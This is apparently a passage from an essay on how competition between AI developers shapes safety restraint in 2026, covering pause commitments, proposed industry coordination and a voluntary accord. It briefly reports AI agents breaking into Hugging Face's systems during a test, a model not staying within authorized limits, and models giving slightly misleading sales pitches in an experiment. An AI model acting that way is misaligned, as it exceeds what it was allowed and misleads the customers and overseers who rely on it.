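In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition would make a lead matter in this way, because a developer that is six months ahead can pause for three months and stay in front, but one that is a month ahead would fall two months behind. A developer might also think that pausing alone would make the world less safe by letting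 less careful rivals take the lead. In both cases, its decision depends on what its competitors are likely to do.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps require other developers or governments to take part. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

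Developers have also paused training and delayed or dropped releases without waiting for an agreement. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped plans to release a model in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

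These delays show that competition does not prevent all restraint, and they support Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding. A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem for its owner as well as others, so developers have their own reasons to correct it. The delays are weaker evidence that developers will correct faults that customers like or don't notice, such as the slightly misleading sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment.

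On September 29, six large technology companies and the US government signed an accord that calls for internal safety controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that abandoned its controls to get ahead would face no penalty under it.
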